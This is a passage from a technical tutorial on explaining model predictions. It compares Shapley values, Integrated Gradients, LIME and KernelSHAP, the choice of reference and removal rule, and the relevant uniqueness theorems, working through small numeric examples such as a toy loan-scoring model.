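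With fitting draws, a feature that the model never receives can still get a share. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on US health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Independent draws gave body mass index a share of zero. Fitting draws gave it a nonzero share because it correlates with the other features, and adding it to the explanation reduced the shares of the features that the model did use.

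The copy example also shows a different weakness of independent draws. The two features are always equal in the data, so the models x1, x2 and 100·x1 − 99·x2 give identical outputs for every person. Independent draws give them shares of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99), while fitting draws give all three (½, ½). The shares of 100 and −99 describe the formula correctly, but only by using its outputs for people whose two features differ, and no such people exist.

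In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) think this is a good reason to prefer fitting draws. Independent draws splice together parts of different inputs, and the model may behave erratically on the results because it wasn't trained on anything like them. They tested this with an outlier detector and 20 features that normally move together. In each outlier, the first five features broke the pattern, so they should have had the largest shares. With independent draws, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was hardly any noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level, because the splicing created outliers of its own by combining features that didn't belong together. Fitting draws had a far lower error rate.

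Their other experiment concerns discrimination. They trained a network to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. With independent draws, sex now had an overall share of zero, but with fitting draws, the explanations of the two networks were similar. An auditor who relied on independent draws could have concluded that the discrimination was gone.

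That example is persuasive about the zero, but the other number still isn't a reliable test for discrimination. As the body mass index case shows, fitting draws can give sex a share simply because sex correlates with something the model uses for good reason. An auditor would do better to compare the model's decisions and errors for men and women directly.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they support each option with one experiment. For loans from the LendingClub website, they ranked each applicant's features by their shares, then set up to ten of them to the average, one by one. The predicted log odds of default fell much more when the ranking came from independent draws than when it came from fitting draws. This result was almost guaranteed because their model is linear in the log odds, and for a linear model a feature's share under independent draws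 is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average. The experiment does show that fitting draws are a poor guide to which inputs to change.

In support of fitting draws, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Fitting draws recovered more of the 40 genes than independent draws did, because they spread credit across each group. But a different linear model, which spreads weight across correlated genes, also recovered more of them using independent draws. That model took seconds to train, whereas the calculations for fitting draws took six hours. A scientist who wants to learn about the genes may be better off changing the model than the attribution method.

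Fitting draws are also harder to get right. With many features, hardly anyone in a dataset matches the applicant on all the features kept, so the analyst has to model how the features depend on each other. Chen and colleagues assumed a normal distribution, while Frye and colleagues trained neural networks. So two analysts who both use fitting draws can still get different shares.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between independent and fitting draws as controversial. Two of the three researchers who argued for independent draws in 2019 later moved towards a compromise. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) accept that independent draws depend on how the model behaves in places that may not matter in practice, but they find fitting draws too dependent on the distribution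 of the data. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* adds that someone can manipulate the results under either rule by changing the model where data are scarce, and proposes another compromise.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead bases attributions on what would happen in the world if somebody changed the feature. In the copy example, if x1 causes x2, changing x2 doesn't affect x1, so the shares are (1, 0). If x2 causes x1, changing either one changes the output, so the shares are (½, ½). This approach is appealing if we know which features cause which, but often we don't.

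For explaining one decision by one model, the better default seems to be drawing replacement values independently of the kept features, or using a carefully chosen fixed reference, because features the model ignores then get zero attribution. The analyst should check that the resulting inputs are plausible, since an attribution that depends on unrealistic cases, such as surgeons with a student's income, isn't very useful. Drawing values that fit the kept features makes more sense if the aim is to learn which facts about a person predict the outcome.

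### The output and the grouping of features

Classifiers usually compute an unbounded score for each class, called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities. Sarpong and Commey explain the logit, while Frye and colleagues explain probabilities. The choice matters a great deal near 0% or 100%. In a model with two classes, a feature that raises the log odds from 4 to 6 has a share of 2 on that scale, but raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Changing the scale can also remove saturation. For the photograph above, −ln(1 − f) equals 5x, which has the same slope everywhere.

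The probability of a class also depends on the logits of the other classes. Suppose an image patch leaves the logit for "cat" at 2 and lowers the logit for "dog" from 2 to 0. If these are the only classes, the probability of "cat" rises from 50% to 88%. The patch gets credit for the whole rise if we explain the probability, but no credit if we explain the logit for "cat". A user who sees only the probability will probably want it explained, but a developer who wants to know what the network recognises as a cat may prefer the logit.

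Grouping features can also change the attribution. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares and found that the attribution focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. A small square may remove too little to matter, since the surrounding pixels still show what is there.

Combining features can also change the shares of features outside the group. In the earlier study-room model, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, equal splitting gives the book 3.67 and the desk and lamp together 1.33. If the analyst treats the desk and lamp as one feature, the 2 points from the interaction are split between two features instead of three, so the book gets 4 and the pair gets 1.

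Grouping features is sometimes the best way to resolve a disagreement about removal rules. If x1 and its copy x2 count as a single feature, that feature gets a share of 1 under both independent and fitting draws. The attribution no longer shows which column the model uses, but this is unlikely to matter to an applicant whose income appears in both.

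## Dividing interactions: Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

Two analysts who agree on the question, the reference and the removal rule can still divide an interaction differently. For the running model, x1·x2² − 0.4·x1, the Shapley values are (0.1, 0.5), while Integrated Gradients gives (−0.067, 0.667). Both pairs sum to 0.6, but the loan helps the applicant according to the Shapley values and hurts them according to Integrated Gradients.

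### Shapley values

Shapley values average each feature's effect over every order in which the features can be switched on. For the running model, the two orders give attributions of (−0.4, 1.0) and (0.6, 0), as shown earlier, so the Shapley values are (0.1, 0.5).

For n features, the formula is

φ(i) = the sum, over all sets S without i, of |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where v(S) is again the output when only the features in S have their actual values. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, for example, i comes first in a third of the orders, last in another third, and directly after each of the other two in a sixth.

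An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of features, which means 1,024 outputs for ten features and about a billion for thirty. Most software therefore uses a sample of orders, a shortcut for a particular kind of model such as decision trees, or a weighted regression (KernelSHAP). Even sampling can be slow, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a single order takes 10,000 runs of the model for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

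Shapley values are the only division that meets four conditions for every possible v:

- efficiency: the shares add up to the total change, which is the same as completeness
- dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets nothing
- symmetry: two features that have the same effect in every situation get equal shares
- linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two other functions, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares

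*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a proof that also shows why the split is equal. Suppose v equals 1 if every feature in some set S is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside S never change the output, so they get nothing. Features inside S are interchangeable, so they get equal shares of 1/|S|, which add up to 1. Any v is a constant plus a weighted sum of these simple functions, with the effects m(S) as the weights, so linearity determines the shares for every other v. For the running model, the weights are −0.4 for x1, 0 for x2 and 1.0 for the pair.

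The symmetry condition is necessary. Lundberg and Lee thought it followed from their other conditions, but *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. For the model x1·x2·x3, always switching the features on in the same order, with x3 last, gives x3 all the credit and still meets the other conditions. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) includes a symmetry condition in its uniqueness theorem for SHAP.

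### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the reference r to the input x. A feature's share is

(x_i − r_i) · the average slope for feature i at the points r + t·(x − r), as t goes from 0 to 1

In the running model, these points are (t, t). The slope there is t² − 0.4 for the loan and 2t² for the payment record. Since t² averages 1/3, the loan's share is 1/3 − 0.4 = −0.067 and the payment record's is 2/3 = 0.667. The loan's share is negative because its slope is negative until t reaches about 0.63, and the positive slopes after that don't fully offset it.

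In practice, software averages the slopes at a limited number of points. Five evenly spaced points (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) give −0.07 and 0.66. Their sum, 0.59, includes some integration error. Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300 points. Each point gives the slopes for all the features at once, so the number of points doesn't have to grow with the number of features.

Integrated Gradients relies on the model's slopes, so it doesn't work for decision trees, whose output is flat except where it jumps. It can also fail for neural networks, which often contain kinks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example of max(x1, x2), explained at (1, 1) against (0, 0). The line between these points lies entirely along the kink, where the slopes don't exist. If the line crosses kinks only at isolated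 points, the shares are well defined, and smoothing the kinks slightly barely changes them.

Attributions computed along other paths from the reference to the input also satisfy completeness. At each small step along a path, the change in output is the sum of each feature's slope times its small change, and these steps add up to the total change in output. Sarpong and Commey list variants that adapt the path to the model, gradually remove blur from an image, or use a generative model to choose the inputs along the way. Switching features on one at a time also follows a path, along the edges of a square or cube. Shapley values average the attributions from all the edge paths, while Integrated Gradients uses only the diagonal.

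### Why the two methods disagree

The term x1^a·x2^b rises from 0 to 1 as both features go from 0 to 1. Along the diagonal, where both features equal t, its slope for x1 is a·t^(a+b−1), which averages a/(a + b). Integrated Gradients therefore divides the term in proportion to the exponents. For x1·x2², it gives one third to the loan and two thirds to the payment record. Shapley values give half to each, whatever the exponents. Because the loan also has a main effect of −0.4, its total attribution is positive with Shapley values (1/2 − 0.4 = 0.1) and negative with Integrated Gradients (1/3 − 0.4 ≈ −0.07).

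Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a more extreme example, x1^100·x2, with both features going from 0 to 2. Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of the output to x1. They find this equitable and consider an equal split naive. Their view is reasonable if we judge features by the effect of small changes, since raising x1 by 1% multiplies the output by 2.7, while raising x2 by 1% increases it by only 1%. But returning either feature to 0 removes the whole output, so in that sense the features are equally necessary and an equal split is sensible.

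The methods can disagree even when the output is the same at the baseline and the input. The function x1·(1 − x1)·x2 equals 0 for all four on-off combinations, so both Shapley values are 0. Integrated Gradients gives −1/6 to x1 and 1/6 to x2, because the output rises and then falls along the line from the baseline to the input, and the two features contribute differently to the rise and the fall.

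### Shapley values as a line integral

A result by Guillermo Owen makes the comparison more exact. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extends v from on-off combinations to everything in between. Suppose each feature i is present with probability p_i, independently of the others. The multilinear extension, g, is the average output:

g(p) = the sum, over all sets S, of v(S) times the probability that exactly the features in S are present

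For the running model, only two of the four outputs are nonzero, so

g(p1, p2) = −0.4·p1·(1 − p2) + 0.6·p1·p2 = p1·p2 − 0.4·p1

The function g is the running model without the square. Owen's theorem, which *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) writes out in full, states that a feature's Shapley value is the average slope of g along the diagonal from (0, ..., 0) to (1, ..., 1). Shapley values are therefore Integrated Gradients applied to g instead of f. The loan's slope is t − 0.4, which averages 0.1, and the payment record's slope is t, which averages 0.5.

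The two functions agree at the corners and differ in between. At the midpoint, f is −0.075, the score of one applicant with half a loan who pays half the bills on time, while g is 0.05, the average score of the four applicants at the corners. If a model never raises a feature to a power above 1, as with x1·x2, then f and g are the same, and so are the shares.

The theorem also gives a way to estimate Shapley values. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) includes each other feature with probability q, measures the effect of adding feature i, and averages this effect over values of q from 0 to 1.

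There is also a route from Shapley values to Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi cut every feature into m equal pieces and calculate Shapley values for the pieces. As m grows, nearly all the random orders stay close to the diagonal, and the totals approach Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth. In the running model, the loan's part of the interaction works out as 1/3 + 1/(6m):

| Pieces per feature | Share of x1 (loan) | Share of x2 (bills paid on time) |
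|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Shapley values) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.583 |
| 3 | −0.011 | 0.611 |
| 10 | −0.05 | 0.65 |
| Infinitely many (Integrated Gradients) | −0.067 | 0.667 |

Cutting each feature into thirds is enough to change the loan's sign.

### Changing a feature's scale

Suppose the lender stores u = x2² instead of x2. The model becomes x1·u − 0.4·x1 and gives every applicant the same score as before. The input and reference are still (1, 1) and (0, 0). But Integrated Gradients now gives (0.1, 0.5), the same as the Shapley values. The Shapley values don't change, because the four outputs haven't changed.

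The reason is that a straight line in u is a curve in x2. Halfway along the new line, u is 0.5, which corresponds to paying 71% of bills on time instead of 50%. Other powers give other divisions:

| Stored feature u | Joint term | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x2 | x1·u⁴ | (−0.2, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.5) |
| x2 | x1·u² | (−0.067, 0.667) | (0.1, 0.5) |
| x2² | x1·u | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5) |
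| x2⁴ | x1·√u | (0.267, 0.333) | (0.1, 0.5) |

With a suitable power, Integrated Gradients can give the loan any part of the interaction between none and all of it.

Neither implementation invariance nor affine scale invariance, two of the method's advertised properties, prevents this. Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for two networks that compute the same function, but a network that takes u as input computes a different function from one that takes x2. Affine scale invariance covers only changes of unit and zero point, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Standardising a feature by its mean and standard deviation therefore leaves the attributions unchanged, but taking the logarithm of income can change them.

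This dependence can be a serious fault, because two lenders that make identical decisions could give the same applicant opposite explanations of the decision, and a lender could choose the scale that gives the more convenient one. But a scale can also contain information about what counts as halfway. If x2 is the fraction of bills paid on time, halfway means paying half of them on time, and the square means that improvements matter more for people who already pay most of their bills on time. Shapley values don't reflect this at all, and would be the same if x2² were x2^100.

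So the dependence on scale is easier to defend when a feature has a natural scale, and few features do. Even pixel brightness is usually stored on a nonlinear scale. If an attribution's sign changes between two equally reasonable scales, the sign reflects the choice of scale more than it reflects the applicant.

Shapley values instead depend on how features are grouped, as the study-room model, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, showed earlier. With Integrated Gradients, the book gets 3.67 whether or not the desk and lamp count as one feature. The combined feature, s, is squared in the interaction term 2·s²·book, so it gets two thirds of that term, the same share the desk and lamp got together.

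### Origins in cost sharing

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both come from economics. In Shapley's games, each player either takes part or doesn't. Later work applied the idea to cost sharing, where each participant demands some amount of a good and the total cost must be divided among them. Sundararajan and Najmi map this problem onto feature attribution. The cost function corresponds to the model, the amounts demanded to the feature values, the payments to the features' shares, and a demand of zero to the reference.

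In *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974), Robert Aumann and Shapley considered games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. In a random order, the players who come before any given player are almost a perfect sample of all players. Halfway through, for example, about half of each type is present. The value therefore depends only on the diagonal, where every type is present in the same proportion. The resulting formula averages slopes along the diagonal, exactly as Integrated Gradients does. *The Shapley value in the non differentiable case* (1988) extends the formula to a wider class of games. In *Allocation of Shared Costs* (1982), Billera and Heath were inspired by this work to set unit costs for goods made by a common process, and proved that only one procedure has four desirable properties.

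Friedman and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, compare the main approaches. They consider methods that are additive in the cost function and charge nothing to a participant who never affects the cost, then add further conditions two at a time:

- Scale invariance and demand monotonicity lead to averages over orders, which include Shapley values.
- Scale invariance and average-cost pricing for identical goods lead to the Aumann-Shapley method, which corresponds to Integrated Gradients.
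- Demand monotonicity and an upper bound on payments for identical goods lead to a method called serial cost sharing.

No other combination of these four conditions is possible, so no method can satisfy them all.

### Why two uniqueness theorems do not conflict

Sundararajan and Najmi show that infinitely many methods satisfy the four classical conditions for Shapley values when the conditions are applied directly to a model with continuous features. The conditions determine a single method for v because v contains only the model's outputs with each feature switched on or off. The two features play the same role in v for the running model's interaction, so symmetry requires an equal split. But swapping x1 and x2 in the model itself changes x1·x2², so symmetry doesn't determine how to split the interaction there.

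Singling out one method therefore takes more conditions. Demand monotonicity requires that raising a feature not lower its share if the output never falls when that feature rises. This condition leads to Shapley values with a single reference input, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley. Proportionality requires the shares to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. This condition leads to Integrated Gradients.

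Shapley values violate proportionality in the paper's example, (x1 + x2)³, which equals 216 at (5, 1). Integrated Gradients divides the 216 into 180 for x1 and 36 for x2, or 36 per unit of each feature. The Shapley values are 170 and 46, or 34 per unit of x1 and 46 per unit of x2. If the features are thousands of pounds in two bank accounts and the model uses only the total, it seems odd that a pound in the smaller account counts for more.

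Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity. Take the model min(x1, x2) with a reference of (0, 0). At (1, 0.5), the output is 0.5 and Integrated Gradients gives all of it to x2, which is the smaller feature along the whole line. Raising x2 to 3 increases the output to 1, but x2's share falls to 0 because x1 is now the smaller one. The Shapley value of x2 rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this model at (1, 3), admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. (For a similar case, at (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives 0.5 each.)

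Both uniqueness theorems can be true because they use different lists of conditions. Only one method meets each list, and no method meets both. Anyone who cites "the unique fair attribution" has chosen one of these lists, perhaps without noticing.

Shapley values also require choosing v first. Sundararajan and Najmi show how much this choice matters with data on 442 diabetes patients and a linear model that uses only three of ten features. They used fitting draws, averaging only over patients who matched exactly on the features kept. As with body mass index in the earlier example, the unused features got nonzero shares. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical shares, because no two patients matched on any feature. Whichever feature came first in an order then identified the patient and received the whole difference. The theorem still holds for that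 v, but the condition about dummy features no longer guarantees a zero share for features that the model ignores.

### Four characterisations of Integrated Gradients

The early uniqueness proofs for Integrated Gradients had gaps. Sundararajan and colleagues originally claimed that it was the only single-path method that treats symmetric features equally. Other researchers found counterexamples, such as paths that are straight when the symmetric features have equal values and bend otherwise. Results about costs are also hard to apply to models, partly because costs never fall when demand rises, but a model's output may fall when a feature's value rises.

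Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the argument. They first consider methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy condition and a condition that they call non-decreasing positivity. The last of these forbids negative shares if no feature ever lowers the output on the way from the reference to the input. For smooth models, every such method is a weighted average over paths on which no feature turns back. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both qualify. They then single out Integrated Gradients in four ways:

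1. It is the only method that uses a single path of this kind, treats symmetric features equally and satisfies affine scale invariance, which forces the path to have the same shape for every input.
2. It is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality.
3. It is the only method for smooth models that satisfies linearity, completeness, the dummy condition and symmetric monotonicity. Roughly, if the output is at least as sensitive to one feature as to another everywhere between the reference and the input, the more sensitive feature must get at least as large a share per unit of distance. Networks with kinks need a slightly stronger version.
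4. It is the only method that divides products of powers in proportion to their exponents and gives shares for a smooth model that are the limit of the shares for its Taylor approximations.

Some of these theorems are better reasons to use the method than others. The fourth nearly assumes its conclusion, and the first excludes Shapley values only because it allows a single path. Proportionality and symmetric monotonicity are more substantial. They are attractive when features share a unit, as pixels or sums of money do, but it's less clear why anyone should compare sensitivity per unit between the size of a loan and the fraction of bills paid on time. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say that proportionality seems at first more sensible for costs than for models, and they doubt there is a single best method.

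### Fourteen methods as reallocations of the same effects

Deng and colleagues put these methods and a dozen others into one formula. They expand the model around the reference into products of powers, as in a Taylor series. The terms that contain exactly the features in S add up to the effect m(S). Feature i's attribution is then

a(i) = the sum, over all sets S, of w(i, S)·m(S)

where S can be a single feature, and w(i, S) is the fraction of that effect that the method gives to feature i. For Integrated Gradients, the fraction depends on the exponents, so one has to work it out term by term. The running model gives:

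| Method | Main effects given to a feature | Interactions given to a feature | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | its own | an equal part of each one it belongs to | (0.1, 0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients | its own | a part of each term in proportion to its exponent | (−0.067, 0.667) |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | its own | all of each one it belongs to | (0.6, 1.0) |
| Occlusion, both features as one patch | its own and the other feature's | all of each one that involves the patch | (0.6, 0.6) |

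Several of the remaining methods average one of these over many references. Expected gradients does this with Integrated Gradients, and Prediction Difference does it with occlusion. Others break the principles for fair division that Deng and colleagues propose. For example, Deep Taylor, which passes scores backwards through a neural network, sorts features into a positive and a negative group. It gives the negative features no credit and assigns effects that involve only those features to the positive ones.

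The formula explains much of the disagreement between methods, but some of its entries should be read with care. Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's value by the model's slope in that feature at the input, which gives (0.6, 2) for the running model. Deng and colleagues list it as the part of the expansion that is linear in each feature. In an expansion around the reference, that part is (−0.4, 0), so Gradient × Input does not really reallocate the same effects.

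They also list DeepSHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks, as splitting interactions equally, but it doesn't do so for every network because it works layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if a network computes x1·x2·x3 by multiplying x1 and x2 first, the shares are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, whereas an equal split would give 1/3 each. Multiplying x2 and x3 first gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. DeepLIFT Rescale, which appears in the list with the same weights as Integrated Gradients, can also give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

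You can't tell from the shares alone whether a model has interactions, however the method divides them. For example, the additive model 0.1·x1 + 0.5·x2 has the same Shapley values as the running model. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* applies Integrated Gradients twice to get a number for each pair of features. The running model gets −0.289 for x1 with itself, 0.444 for x2 with itself, and 0.222 for each of the two mixed pairs. Each feature's numbers add up to its Integrated Gradients share. In an additive model, the mixed numbers would be zero. The number for x2 with itself is not a main effect, though, because x2 has no effect on its own in the running model. The method recovered the known interactions of an eight-feature test function from a model trained on 500 samples.

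### Objections to Shapley values

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Shapley values don't suit most of the purposes people use them for. Some of their objections concern the removal rule, including the difficulty of estimating fitting draws. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates these draws with general-purpose models for tabular data. That may reduce the work, but it doesn't settle whether fitting draws are the right choice.

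Redundant features raise a more basic objection. Suppose the running model's payment record appears in two identical columns, and knowing one reveals the other, as with fitting draws. The loan now comes before both columns in only a third of the orders, so its Shapley value rises from 0.1 to (1/3)·(−0.4) + (2/3)·0.6 ≈ 0.27, even though the second column adds no information.

Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed using only orders in which causes come before their effects. If the second column is a copy of the first, the copy always comes later and gets nothing. Kumar and colleagues accept that this helps but dislike how much the answer depends on prior causal knowledge. They also expect the other features to get their original shares back. But if the three remaining orders have equal weight, the loan still gets 0.27. Treating the two columns as one feature is simpler and restores the loan's original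 share of 0.1.

They also question linearity, here in the form of the additivity axiom. Two economists, Osborne and Rubinstein, describe it as mathematically convenient and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms. Without it, a method could give equal shares to all features that have any effect. In the toy credit score, income and debt would get 30 points each instead of 50 and 10. Additivity therefore makes Shapley values sensible for additive models, but the critics see less reason for it elsewhere. One reply is that many non-additive models are averages of simpler ones. A random forest averages its trees' predictions, and Sundararajan and Najmi think its attributions should be the average of the trees' attributions.

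Shapley values have been criticized for giving the features in a simple product equal shares, whatever the features' values. This criticism applies equally to Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero.

Shapley values are a poor guide for applicants who want to know what to change. The paper's example is a model with one feature, 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with x = 1 scores 2 against an average of 0, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. Their score is already at its maximum, but they might conclude from the +2 that raising x further would help. The model's slope is a better guide here because it is zero at x = 1, which correctly indicates that a slight increase in x would bring no meaningful gain.

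A carefully chosen reference solves part of the problem. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reference that matches the applicant on anything the applicant can't change, such as age, so that all the credit goes to features the applicant can change. Merrick and Taly, in *The Explanation Game*, also interpret the shares relative to a chosen reference. Even with a good reference, a Shapley value may not equal the effect of any single change. In the running model, the loan's 0.1 is the average of −0.4 and +0.6, and switching the loan between its two values never changes the score by 0.1.

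Kumar and colleagues also doubt that dividing credit matches how people explain things. In their example, beetles grow long wings if the temperature is right and they have at least one of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people tend to name the temperature as the cause, because neither mutation was necessary by itself. Shapley values partly reflect this, giving temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6 if all three conditions are absent in the reference. But these numbers don't show that the temperature was necessary and the mutations were interchangeable.

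More worryingly, in a study that the paper cites, many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented and still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. Another study found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Both results weaken the argument that Shapley values are good explanations because they have good mathematical properties, though neither shows that the values are wrong.

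*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output, and proves that irrelevant features can get larger Shapley values than relevant ones. Even in a simple model, an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value. Suppose that a model approves anyone who has a job or savings, and that each is equally likely to be present or absent, independently of the other. For an applicant with a job and no savings, the job alone guarantees approval, so savings are irrelevant. Yet the Shapley values are 0.375 for the job and −0.125 for savings, because having no savings lowers the chance of approval when the applicant's job status is unknown. Someone who wants to know which facts were enough for approval should use the minimal sets, since Shapley values measure how far each fact moves the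 average output.

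## Measuring the response near the input: LIME and SmoothGrad

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divide the change in the model's output from a reference to the input, while LIME and SmoothGrad describe how the output responds when the input changes. Both LIME and SmoothGrad start with a neighbourhood, a set of altered inputs, each with a weight. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs over the neighbourhood, and SmoothGrad averages the model's slopes over it. For the running model, x1·x2² − 0.4·x1, LIME can give (0.1, 0.5) and SmoothGrad gives about (0.6, 2).

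### How LIME works

The procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced has five steps:

1. Choose simplified features that are either on or off, such as whole words or patches of a photograph.
2. Make altered copies of the input by switching off features at random, and run the model on each copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ is the kernel width. A smaller width puts more of the weight on the closest copies.
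4. Select at most K features with the Lasso, a kind of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, then fit a linear formula to those features by weighted least squares.
5. Report the coefficients.

In the running model, switching a feature off means setting it to its reference value of 0, so there are only four possible copies. Let z1 and z2 be 1 when the corresponding feature is on and 0 when it is off. If all four copies have equal weight, the best linear formula is −0.25 + 0.1·z1 + 0.5·z2, so LIME's attributions are (0.1, 0.5).

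Now suppose a copy's weight halves for each feature switched off. The original has a weight of 1, the two copies with one feature off have ½ each, and the copy with both off has ¼. The best formula becomes −0.44 + 0.27·z1 + 0.67·z2.

| Copy | Model's output | Formula with equal weights | Formula with halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Loan only | −0.4 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Payment record only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
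| Both off | 0 | −0.25 | −0.44 |

Neither formula reproduces the output of 0.6 for the input. The second is closer at the input but further off at the reference, as expected from its weights. Its coefficients add up to 0.93, so they aren't shares of the 0.6.

Each coefficient is an average effect. With equal weights, the loan's two possible effects, −0.4 and +0.6, average to 0.1. With halving, the +0.6 counts twice as much as the −0.4, so the average is (1/3)·(−0.4) + (2/3)·0.6 = 0.27.

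The same reasoning applies to other weights of this kind. Let q be the weighted proportion of copies in which a given feature is on. Each feature's coefficient is its whole main effect plus a fraction q^(s−1) of every interaction it belongs to, where s is the number of features in the interaction. With equal weights, q is 1/2. If the weight halves for each feature switched off, q is 2/3. As the kernel narrows, q approaches 1 and the coefficients approach the full effects, (0.6, 1.0).

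LIME's sampling rule acts as another set of weights on the copies. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly draw the number of features to keep, then which ones, whereas many later analyses switch each feature off with probability one half. With ten features, the first rule keeps exactly five in about a tenth of the copies, and the second does so in about a quarter.

The limit K keeps the list short enough to read, but it can hide a feature. With K = 1 and equal weights, the fit keeps the payment record and drops the loan. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that a model may be too nonlinear for any linear formula to describe it, even close to the input. They suggest telling users how well the formula fits, which the coefficients alone don't show. In the running model, the formula accounts for 51% of the variation in the four outputs with equal weights and 70% with halving.

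### The weights that give Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make this regression return Shapley values. For M features, a copy with k of them on needs a weight of

(M − 1) / [C(M, k)·k·(M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. There must also be no penalty on the coefficients and no limit on their number. The regression with these weights is KernelSHAP.

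The weight is infinite when every feature is off and when every feature is on, so the formula must match the model exactly at the reference and at the input. The coefficients must therefore add up to the difference between the two outputs, which is completeness. Software can enforce these two constraints algebraically or use a very large weight. The documentation of the package *shapr* (2025) gives one million as an example.

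For the running model, the constraints set the intercept to 0 and make the coefficients a and b add up to 0.6. The other two copies have equal weight, so the regression minimises (−0.4 − a)² + (0 − b)² under these constraints, which gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.5.

The equally weighted fit gave the same coefficients, but only because there are two features. For the study-room model, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, equal weights on all eight copies give 3.5 for the book and 0.5 each for the desk and lamp. These are Banzhaf values, another concept from game theory, and they add up to 4.5 instead of 5. The Shapley values are 3.67, 0.67 and 0.67. With three features, KernelSHAP also gives the six intermediate copies equal weights, so the two constraints account for the whole difference.

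With more features, how the weights change with the number of features on also matters. For ten features, KernelSHAP gives a copy with one feature on the same weight as a copy with nine on, and 70 times the weight of a copy with five on. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features are turned off. A copy with nearly everything off is useful for Shapley values because it shows what a feature does when it comes early in an order, but LIME treats it as far from the input and gives it less weight. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that this choice of weights significantly changes how the regression credits nonlinear effects.

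Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are heuristic and break completeness. That is a good objection if the user wants shares. But their own weights give a lot of weight to copies with only one word left, which is odd if the user wants to know how the model behaves when one or two words are missing.

### Bins and kernel width

For tables of numbers, LIME's software by default divides each feature's range into four bins, each containing a quarter of the training data. It makes a copy by choosing a bin at random for every feature and drawing a value within it. A feature counts as on if its value falls in the same bin as the original value. The copy's weight depends on how many features have changed bins.

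Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived what this procedure computes when the number of copies is large. If the kernel is wide, a feature's coefficient is the model's average output when that feature is in the original's bin, minus its average output when the feature is in another bin. The software draws the features independently, even if they are correlated in the training data.

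Suppose applicants in the running example are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on both features. The input (1, 1) lies in the top bin for each feature, and a wide kernel gives coefficients of about (−0.03, 0.29). The loan's coefficient is negative because x2² averages 1/3 over the copies, which is less than 0.4. An applicant at (0.8, 0.8) falls in the same bins and so gets the same explanation, although the model scores that applicant 0.19 and the applicant at (1, 1) 0.6. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the coefficients therefore can't be accurate for everyone in a bin.

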